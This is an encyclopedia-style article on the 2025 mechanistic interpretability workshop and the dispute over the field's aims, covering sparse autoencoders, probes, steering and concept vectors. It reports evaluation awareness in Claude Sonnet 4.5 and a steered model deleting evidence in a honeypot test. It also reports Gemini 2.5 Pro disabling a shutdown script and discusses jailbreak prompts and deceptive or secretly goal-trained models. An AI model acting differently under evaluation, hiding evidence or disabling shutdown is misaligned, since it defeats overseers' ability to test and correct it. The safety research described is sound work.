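# The NeurIPS 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in San Diego and its invited talks

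## Mechanistic interpretability and its workshops in Vienna and San Diego

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is a one-day meeting, held alongside large machine-learning conferences, for researchers who study how neural networks work internally. The first was held in Vienna on 27 July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the second in San Diego on 7 December 2025, at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). More than 600 people attended the San Diego workshop, where Been Kim of Google DeepMind, Sarah Schwettmann of the research lab Transluce and Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic gave the keynote talks. That week, researchers were publicly arguing over whether the field should aim for a full account of how networks work or for tools for particular safety problems.

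### What the field studies

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The designers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to translate a sentence or recognise a dog.

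Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's weights and activations produce its outputs. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input. A neuron is a unit that produces one such number. The organisers of the ICML (2024) workshop described the work as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". In practice, a researcher breaks the network into parts, guesses what one of them does, and tests the guess by changing that part and observing the effect on the output. The test matters because a part can be active whenever a behaviour occurs without causing it.

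Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour, and Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures built on behaviour alone are weak against a model that has learned to deceive. Evidence from inside the network might reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. They add that it is still unclear whether today's mechanistic methods are good enough to provide it.

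Researchers describe their findings in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mix of neurons. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Others soon found single neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

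A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a computation. The best-known example in language models involves components called induction heads. One component records, for each word, which word came just before it. A second uses that record to find an earlier place where the current word appeared, and predicts the word that followed it. If an unusual surname followed "Doctor" earlier in the text, the model will therefore tend to predict the same surname when "Doctor" appears again.

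The dispute over the field's aims also involves two simpler tools, linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a chosen concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers used probes to build a large catalogue of what networks represent. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations, or subtracts from them, to change the model's behaviour. If adding a direction makes a model answer in French, the direction has some causal effect on the output, which a probe alone could not show.

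### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so a network can't be explained by going through it neuron by neuron and writing down what each one stands for. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

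For example, suppose a piece of a network has two neurons, so that its activations are points in a plane, and must store three features. Two features could each have their own axis, but three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the network spreads them evenly, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). To store an input, it multiplies the direction of each active feature by that feature's strength and adds the results. To read a feature back, it takes the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the first coordinates together, multiplying the second coordinates together, and adding the two products. Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, with either of the others.

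If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readouts are therefore 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two −0.5 readouts are interference. Networks commonly contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the interference in this case.

| Active features | Readouts | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| First at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
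| First at 1, second at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme starts to fail when two features are active at once. If both have strength 1, the network recovers the right two but at half their true strength. If one is much weaker than the other, the network outputs zero for the weaker one. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and the network produces the same output as it would for an input with no features.

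So the arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Suppose each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Then of the inputs that activate any of the three, only about 1% activate more than one, so the network gains a third feature with very little interference. If each were active on half of all inputs, the figure would be 57%. Most properties of text are sparse (few sentences concern the Golden Gate Bridge or contain a line of Python). Larger networks can also represent more features than the example in the plane suggests, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more than thousands of directions that are all nearly at right angles. The interference between any two of them is then much smaller than a half.

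The example also accounts for polysemantic neurons. The first neuron responds to all three features, while the second goes up for the second feature and down for the third. Either neuron would be confusing to study alone, even though each feature has a well-defined direction. Steering one feature also disturbs the others, because adding the first direction to the activations raises the first readout by 1 and lowers each of the others by a half.

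Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to recover the directions when they don't know them in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The limit to a few features matters because the same activation can be written as more than one sum. In the plane, the three directions add up to zero, so the point (1, 0) is the first feature alone, but it is also twice the first feature plus one each of the other two. Only the preference for fewer features favors the first sum. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers were using SAEs to extract features from models with billions of weights. Their survey also lists ways in which SAEs go wrong, including entries that never activate, duplicate entries, and lists that change with the random seed used in training. That dependence on the seed makes it harder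 to argue that the list is the network's own.

### Vienna, July 2024

Researchers in language processing and computer vision had asked related questions about interpretability for years, sometimes with similar techniques, but the two communities had little to do with each other and often treated their work as separate. The organisers of the ICML workshop also saw a division between industry and academia, which used slightly different notation and terminology. They wanted to bring these two groups together to discuss recent progress and clarify the field's purpose.

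Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind organised the workshop with Fazl Barez, Lawrence Chan, Mor Geva, Atticus Geiger, Max Tegmark and Kayo Yin. The announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), called it the first academic workshop on the subject and "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. The organisers asked for papers of up to four or eight pages by 29 May. They also welcomed software, datasets, tutorials, position pieces and rigorous negative results. Authors could submit work under review elsewhere, which is common at workshops and lets people show research months before a conference or journal publishes it.

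Some of the questions in the call came up again in the following year's argument. The organisers asked how researchers could avoid "interpretability illusions", which are convincing but false explanations of a network. They acknowledged the criticism that the field picked convenient toy tasks. They asked for real problems on which mechanistic methods had beaten strong, simpler methods, such as fine-tuning (training the model a bit more), in a fair comparison. They also listed as an open question whether features and circuits are the right way to think about models.

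The organisers received more than 140 papers, according to a later count by the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), and accepted 93, about two-thirds. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* won the first prize of $1,000, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* won third prize.

The programme began at nine with a talk by David Bau and ended with an hour of talks by Asma Ghandeharioun and Chris Olah, who spoke remotely. There were oral presentations, two rounds of short spotlight talks and two poster sessions in between. The announcement had also listed Jacob Steinhardt, but he is not on the final schedule. Vienna did have a panel, scheduled from noon to one, with Naomi Saphra of Harvard, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and Geiger, who heads the Pr(Ai)²R Group.

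Six months later, industry and academia were mixing as the organisers had hoped, though the workshop may not have had much to do with it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a joint review of the field, brought together people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and several small research organisations. Bau, Biderman, Conmy, Geiger, Nanda and Tegmark all contributed.

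### San Diego, December 2025

Barez, Chan, Geiger, Nanda and Yin, five of the seven Vienna organisers, returned for the second workshop. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop homepage names thirteen organisers and the NeurIPS listing twelve. Eleven appear on both: the five from Vienna, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, Andy Arditi of Northeastern, Stefan Heimersheim of the safety research group FAR.AI, Anna Soligo of Imperial College London and Julius Adebayo of the company Guide Labs. Jemima Jones, the operations lead, and Matthew Wearden of the research training programme MATS appear only on the homepage, and Sarah Wiegreffe only in the NeurIPS listing.

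The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop opened the call for papers on 13 July 2025, with a deadline of 22 August. Short papers could again run to four pages, and long ones now to nine. The organisers would consider anything that helped to "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". This definition is broad enough to include work on a good linear probe that identifies no circuit. A strict reading of the name "mechanistic interpretability" would require a paper to identify a causal mechanism inside the network. In a reminder on 5 August, the organisers promised "an expansive view" of what furthering the field could mean, and invited papers that were under review for NeurIPS itself.

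NeurIPS 2025 also included a related workshop named CogInterp. Its organisers wanted to use methods from cognitive science to describe the cognitive processes of neural networks at a level between behavioural tests and mechanistic interpretability.

The homepage gives the number of submissions for Vienna but not for San Diego, and gives no number of accepted papers. At least some authors had their decisions by 22 September. *Mechinterp Spotlight* (2025) reports that a paper written with Jeremias Ferrao, Matthijs van der Lende and Clement Neo would be a spotlight. *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a brief account of the conference, describes three papers its author presented at the workshop, two of them about superposition. One traced adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes to an input that make a network err, to interference between overlapping features. In the three-feature example, an attacker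 would exploit the unwanted halves. Another examined how correlations in the data affect the arrangement of the overlapping directions, which can, for instance, form ordered circles instead of the three evenly spaced arrows in the example above. The third introduced ContextBench, a benchmark for methods that write fluent text to activate a chosen feature or bring out a chosen behaviour.

On 28 August 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop announced that it would be held on Saturday 6 December, but on 6 September it told subscribers that NeurIPS had moved it to Sunday 7 December. That was the last day of the conference, late for people who hoped to find collaborators there. In November Nanda therefore set up a public directory, described in the workshop's *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (2025), so that researchers could arrange to meet earlier in the week.

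Lee and Arcuschin Moreno put attendance at the San Diego workshop at over 600 in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third edition at ICML 2026. That is about 2% of the 29,000 NeurIPS attendees reported in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a participant's account. The participant counted only about half a dozen posters on AI safety in the main programme and found the subject much livelier at the workshops and side events.

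NeurIPS scheduled the workshop from 8:00 to 17:00 local time in rooms 30A to 30E of the convention centre. The three keynotes were Kim's *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability* (2025), subtitled "15 Years of Research in 15 Mins", Schwettmann's *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) and Olah's *Reflections on Interpretability* (2025), which he again gave remotely. There were at least two poster sessions, since the conference programme lists NeurIPS's *Posters (Session 2)* (2025). The entries for the talks and this poster session give no times, so the order of the speakers is unclear from them. Neither these entries nor the workshop's homepage mentions a panel like the one in Vienna, though there may have been one.

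*My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* describes a full Sunday at the workshop. It says the main talks either addressed the difficulties the field had been having, after a Google DeepMind announcement a few days earlier, or offered a counterpoint and a way forward. Its verdict was "Very interesting, but not the most uplifting vision."

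## Full understanding or useful tools: the dispute in the week of the workshop

On 1 December 2025, six days before the San Diego workshop, Neel Nanda and his mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year they had decided to stop trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Their overall aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, to go well. They now pick a problem that stands in the way of that aim and judge their methods by measured results on today's models. They call this approach pragmatic interpretability, in contrast to ambitious interpretability, which seeks a near-complete account of how a network works.

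Nanda also made the case in a short talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), at a FAR.AI event separate from the workshop. He helped organise the workshop but was not a keynote speaker there. His doubts were already public by then. Wiblin, introducing an interview he recorded with Nanda in July 2025, reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

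The team gave two main reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers could previously only theorise about, such as recognising a test and acting differently because of it. Ambitious work, including the team's own, had also made disappointing progress. The team was arguing about where one more researcher would do the most good, and did not ask everyone to abandon ambitious work. It accepted that much of what it recommended was not mechanistic interpretability.

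### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). At first they judged an SAE by how accurately it could reconstruct a model's activations with a given number of active features. They improved this score but couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. A perfect reconstruction would have been a major success, but that seemed unrealistic, and they did not know how much error an SAE could have and still be useful.

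Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, therefore chose a task that people care about whether or not they care about interpretability. They tried to detect from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The team had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 similar ones for validation, and 3,850 that used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training prompts.

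The linear probe did better than the SAE probes on these unfamiliar prompts, although the researchers had expected SAEs to do well. A linear probe can use any mixture of the activations, including accidental patterns in the training data, whereas a probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter. Probes were scored by the chance that they rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

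Part of the trouble was that the SAEs lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, it did 0.002 worse on familiar test prompts and 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones. They could not tell whether better SAEs would fix this, or whether "harmful intent" is not a combination of a few features in the model.

The comparison was also a little unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had used them to clean the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by using punctuation. The linear probe would presumably have done the same if the researchers had not found the problem with the SAE.

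One task is not much evidence, but tests on other tasks gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, looked for settings that would favor SAE probes and found no consistent advantage. Simpler methods could also match the SAEs' success at spotting bad data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of the study, the researchers recall that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but the gains disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

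The evidence on steering is less settled. Smith and colleagues did not test steering themselves but relied on AxBench, a comparison in which simple methods beat SAEs. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, mentions a reply to AxBench whose title says that SAEs can win.

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so the researcher must already know which concept to look for. The team still thought SAEs, which need no labels, were good at suggesting things nobody had thought to check. In one project the team supervised, researchers studying why models make things up came across features that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about a given person or thing. Steering with those features could make the model invent answers about unfamiliar names or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

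Later work gives some reason for caution even here. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features, and their SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Features in real activations may be easier or harder to recover, but it would be rash to conclude that a model has no feature for deception, for example, because an SAE didn't find one.

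### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda's other main case came from Anthropic. The company tests its models for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage and blackmail, by placing them in invented situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in these tests, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it noticed this, the results would be weak evidence of how it would act in ordinary use.

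Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report on the model, describes how researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the misalignment tests, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were more active in the final version. The researchers then tried to suppress these representations with 14 steering vectors. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

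To make a vector from such a pair, the researchers subtract the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on the other. For a prompt about a test and a prompt about a real user, this gives

v = a(test) − a(real user)

They then subtract v from the activations h while the model works on something else:

h′ = h − v

Suppose activations consist of only two numbers, with a(test) = (2, 1), a(real user) = (0, 1) and h = (3, 4). Then v = (2, 0) and h′ = (1, 4). The second number in h does not change because the activations for the two prompts have the same second number.

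The method subtracts the same v whatever h is. If h were (0, 4), with nothing in the test direction to remove, steering would still push it to (−2, 4). The strength therefore matters, and researchers adjust it by multiplying v by a constant before subtracting. The Anthropic researchers found that weak steering had negligible effects and strong steering made the model incoherent. They chose strengths in between by trial and error.

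| Test | Unsteered: mentions a test | Unsteered: misaligned | Steered: misaligned | Older Claude Sonnet 4: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The honeypots are situations that tempt the model to do something wrong. In one, the model has been leaking a company's techniques to students and gets a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a log. Without steering, the model refused. When the researchers subtracted one of the test-related vectors, it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence. The unsteered model had not mentioned a test, which suggests that it may have recognised one without writing so. The researchers also considered that steering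 might have somewhat damaged the model's reasoning.

To check whether any disturbance of this size would cause bad behaviour, they steered with ten random SAE features and got no misaligned actions on the honeypots. That makes general damage a less likely explanation for the overall result. They couldn't rule out that their vectors also encoded something about good behaviour, although the contrasting prompts don't mention it.

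Google DeepMind's post gives Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate in the experiment as roughly 8%. That was about the highest rate for any vector on one set of tests, and most vectors produced rates between 1% and 5%, or no misalignment. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. The Anthropic researchers concluded that awareness of tests explained only part of the model's improvement over earlier models.

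In his FAR.AI talk, Nanda said that the years of ambitious work had been useless here and that subtracting the activations on a single pair of prompts had worked. This is too harsh on SAEs. The growing SAE features were one of the two findings that led Anthropic's researchers to concentrate on evaluation awareness. In separate, longer multi-turn tests, Anthropic singled out two vectors that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a contrasting pair, and the other was the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. The case does support Nanda's narrower claim that once researchers know which concept they want to suppress, a method that needs very few resources can be as good as one that needs many.

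Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. It is also hard to check whether steering reveals how a released model would really behave, because nobody knows what that behaviour is. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project that uses models deliberately trained to act differently in evaluations, so researchers know what they are trying to uncover.

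### A goal, a proxy task and two weeks

Google DeepMind recommends starting with a "North Star", a goal that would matter for the safety of future systems. In the Sonnet case, this might be to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them. Researchers can't yet experiment on future models, so they pick a proxy task, such as suppressing the behaviour in a current model that shows it. They then start with the methods that take the least effort.

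Sometimes the simplest method doesn't require looking inside the model. The team had studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

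Researchers who would rather follow their curiosity can do so within a time limit, and the team aims for two weeks. At the end, the researcher looks for a proxy task that would confirm the insight. The task can be as simple as predicting what some change to the model will do. A researcher who can't find one may extend the deadline once, and should otherwise drop the idea or try another approach.

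A method can succeed on the proxy and fail on the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any serious deception. A similar problem affected one of the team's favourite proxy tasks, in which researchers tried to discover a goal that others had secretly trained into a model. The researchers had access to some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to elaborate text searches. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, test on different data, and replace the proxy when it stops tracking the goal, which will catch the failures that researchers can think of.

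A commenter on the post doubted that problems in current models were the best proxies, since future models may be much more aware of their situation and may be working against their evaluators. For example, researchers can often extract a secret by writing the start of a model's answer and letting it continue, but a smarter model might recognize the technique. The commenter suggested building this awareness into a test model now to see which methods still work. The reply was that artificial models are fine for testing one specific prediction, but naturally occurring examples are better when they exist.

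The Sonnet work did not follow the recommended order. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did it, told the DeepMind researchers that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help before then. His project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this, and add that Lindsey's small team can explore more freely because it has unusually good research taste and early access to new models. They may be right, but the Sonnet result is still better evidence for simple tools than for choosing a proxy task at the outset.

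### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied on 5 December in a personal capacity. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues for trying to understand networks fully, partly because understanding makes it easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is well-meaning or that it is scheming. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once.

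His other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. The DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models, so it worries less about this.

Ambitious research needs a way to measure progress, and the team's experience with SAEs suggests how badly measurement can go wrong. Gao thinks suitable measures exist. To test an explanation of a feature, a researcher can use it to predict when the feature will be active, replace the real activations with these predictions, and see whether the network still performs well. To test a circuit, the researcher can replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao can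 think of. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve, and uses weaker measures in the meantime.

He can point to progress on these weaker measures. In 2022 researchers found a circuit for a simple behaviour in a small language model. It contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left other parts of the network unexplained. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test is also stricter because they take the averages from general text, whereas averages taken only from examples of the task could leave some information about it in place.

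However, the comparison is between different kinds of network. Gao's group trained new models from scratch to have simple circuits, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao guesses that the approach can be extended to existing models. He also hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small 2018 language model, which might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

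The Google DeepMind team is sceptical of this path because it thinks tiny models are so unlike the most advanced ones that researchers can easily end up studying quirks. It also wants to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks. Gao's tests partly meet this demand, since the team accepts a successful prediction about an intervention as evidence of understanding, but they do not show that the understanding will be useful for safety. Gao asks for patience on that point. The team, which thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, is reluctant to wait.

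A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether the goal makes sense, arguing that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question about the model with certainty would be nearly as hard, in the commenter's view, because some hidden structure elsewhere in the network might overturn the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it only means giving more reliable answers than other methods do. In practice, other parts of a network also sometimes compensate when researchers disable one part, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks the benefit would be large enough to justify trying.

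Another commenter made perhaps the best argument for continuing some ambitious work. If developers find a sign of bad behaviour inside a model and train the model to remove it, the model may still behave just as badly without the sign. This limits how much anyone can rely on a detector. A researcher who understood the cause could try to correct it directly, and might be harder to fool.

### David Bau's answer at the workshop

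The dispute came up at the workshop on 7 December. The organisers had asked David Bau, who had opened the Vienna programme, for his opinion of Nanda's post. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, a written version of his short talk, answers with a story about glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacle lenses, which was valuable and pragmatic work. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to improve the newly invented spyglass, and showed the Venetian Senate distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

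Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance, because it is the first non-human thinking that people can take apart. He did not dismiss the pragmatic work, and he listed detecting deception among his lab's aims. But he considers such work less important than using interpretability to help people learn from AI, which he said the field does too little of.

A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been working on the big scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story is closer to Nanda's position, because Galileo had a question and an observation that could help answer it. But he could not have named a practical benefit in advance. A commenter on the DeepMind post made the same point about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have planned how their theories would change the world before developing them.

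Interpretability has a few modest examples of its own. Potts (2025) points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads, the components that continue repeated text, led to better designs for a different family of language models. The DeepMind team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much the field needs. But they think there is already too much, because many researchers enjoy it most. Neither the team nor Bau offered a way to measure whether there is too much.

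Other speakers at the workshop took up the argument. According to *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, came up twice in the talks as an ambitious alternative to DeepMind's agenda. Later that month Jacob Steinhardt replied to both Nanda and Gao in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post with the same title as Schwettmann's keynote. He wrote that each camp had got something important right and missed something.

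## The talks by Been Kim and Sarah Schwettmann

*NeurIPS 2025* lists Kim's 15-minute talk, *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability*, among its author's favourites of the conference. An option is on a Pareto frontier if every alternative that is better on one goal is worse on another. Suppose three methods of explaining a network are scored out of ten for completeness and for how well a person can ask follow-up questions. Method A gets 9 and 2, B gets 5 and 6, and C gets 4 and 5. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B beats it on both goals.

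The conference listing gives only the title of Kim's talk, so it is unclear which goals she meant. The two in the example come from a paper she published that June, which describes a trade-off between completeness and interactivity. Her talk at an ICML workshop that summer covered agentic interpretability, the subject of the same paper, and inventing new words for what models have learned. Both topics probably came up in San Diego too.

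### Do stripes matter for zebras?

One of Kim's earlier contributions was a method for testing whether a concept matters to a network's predictions. At the time, researchers often explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the answer. Each map covers one picture, so a bright patch on one cat's ears does not show whether ears matter for cats in general. Networks with random weights could also produce maps much like those of trained networks. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to let people choose a concept, such as stripes, and test whether it matters for a whole class of pictures, such as zebras.

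The researcher collects pictures of striped things, perhaps 30 from an image search, and a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets, and the researcher trains a linear classifier on the activations in one layer to tell the two sets apart. The classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

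So far this is just a linear probe, and the network might represent stripes without using them. The researcher therefore takes each zebra picture x and calculates how the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved very slightly in the direction v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for the picture, h turns the activations into a zebra score, and ∇h, the gradient, lists how fast the score rises with each activation. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one picture is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripiness would raise the score. If the gradient for another picture is (1, −1), then S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so more stripiness would lower the score. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, so 80 pictures out of 100 would give 0.8.

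The method counts only whether stripes help in each picture, so a picture in which they barely help counts as much as one in which they are decisive. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and her colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its results differed consistently from 0.5. Stripes passed this check for zebras, as did red for fire engines. A direction can still reflect anything its example pictures have in common. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the direction partly represented suits.

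### New words for machine concepts

A person can use a concept activation vector only for a concept they already have. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. If the program had recognised some general pattern, nobody had a name for it. Researchers including Kim later extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some of what such systems have found.

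Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such concepts. They think familiar words can mislead. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that tracks positive and negative opinions and calls it a sentiment neuron may not look for the ways it differs from what people mean by sentiment. They are also sceptical of trying to map every circuit in a network, arguing that mapping all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to understand the worm.

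To create a word, they add it to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. Each training example is a prompt containing the new word, with a preferred and a rejected response. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

In two of their three experiments, they taught a Gemma model a new word for a human concept. One word made Gemma much better at writing to a requested length. The other was meant to produce more varied answers, and they tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma favours 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number, whereas random guessing would exceed 99% after 40 guesses. The new word raised Gemma's chances substantially.

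In the third experiment, the researchers tried to learn something from the model. Gemma scored its own responses, and they trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma became effusive when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, but refused to give one that was extremely not "good", saying that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word had captured something about its preferences. But the average scores differed only slightly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and a person still has to work out what the word means from the responses.

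A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), describes asking the model to define the word. For a word trained to produce wrong answers, the model's description mentioned incorrect answers. Some of the questions produced no useful responses.

### Models as teachers

Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and colleagues (2025) take this idea of conversation further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In agentic interpretability, a model helps a person understand how the model works over a long conversation, takes the initiative in explaining, and keeps track of what the person knows. For example, a chess model might infer that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and set puzzles that lead gradually to a concept no human player has.

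Kim and her colleagues illustrate this proposal with hypothetical examples and acknowledge an obvious weakness. Models often cannot accurately explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers of a language often cannot state its grammar. A model could also deliberately mislead the person questioning it. They therefore think methods that inspect the network directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while changing its activations, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what researchers could see inside it.

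One way to test such a method is to see whether, after the conversation, the person can predict what the model will do in new cases. This is expensive, and it is hard to repeat because each person's replies change the course of the conversation. Kim and her colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development. The tools described in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) go further, since they are meant for AI agents to read, and language models also test them. It is unclear how well those tests measure whether people would find the tools easy to understand.

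### An explainer that reads 16 concepts at a time

Transluce, Schwettmann's lab, builds open tools for understanding AI systems. Its researchers also use a second model to explain the network to a person, but they train that model for this task. This is a form of automated interpretability, the use of AI to produce and test explanations of networks. At a separate event a few days before the workshop, Belinkov, in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, also called for more automation and agents.

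The conference listing gives only a title for Schwettmann's talk, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, as it does for Kim's. On 18 December, eleven days after the workshop, she and four colleagues published *Predictive Concept Decoders: Training Scalable End-to-End Interpretability Assistants* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Steinhardt, one of the four, announced the paper in a post with the same title as her talk, so she very likely drew on this work at the workshop.

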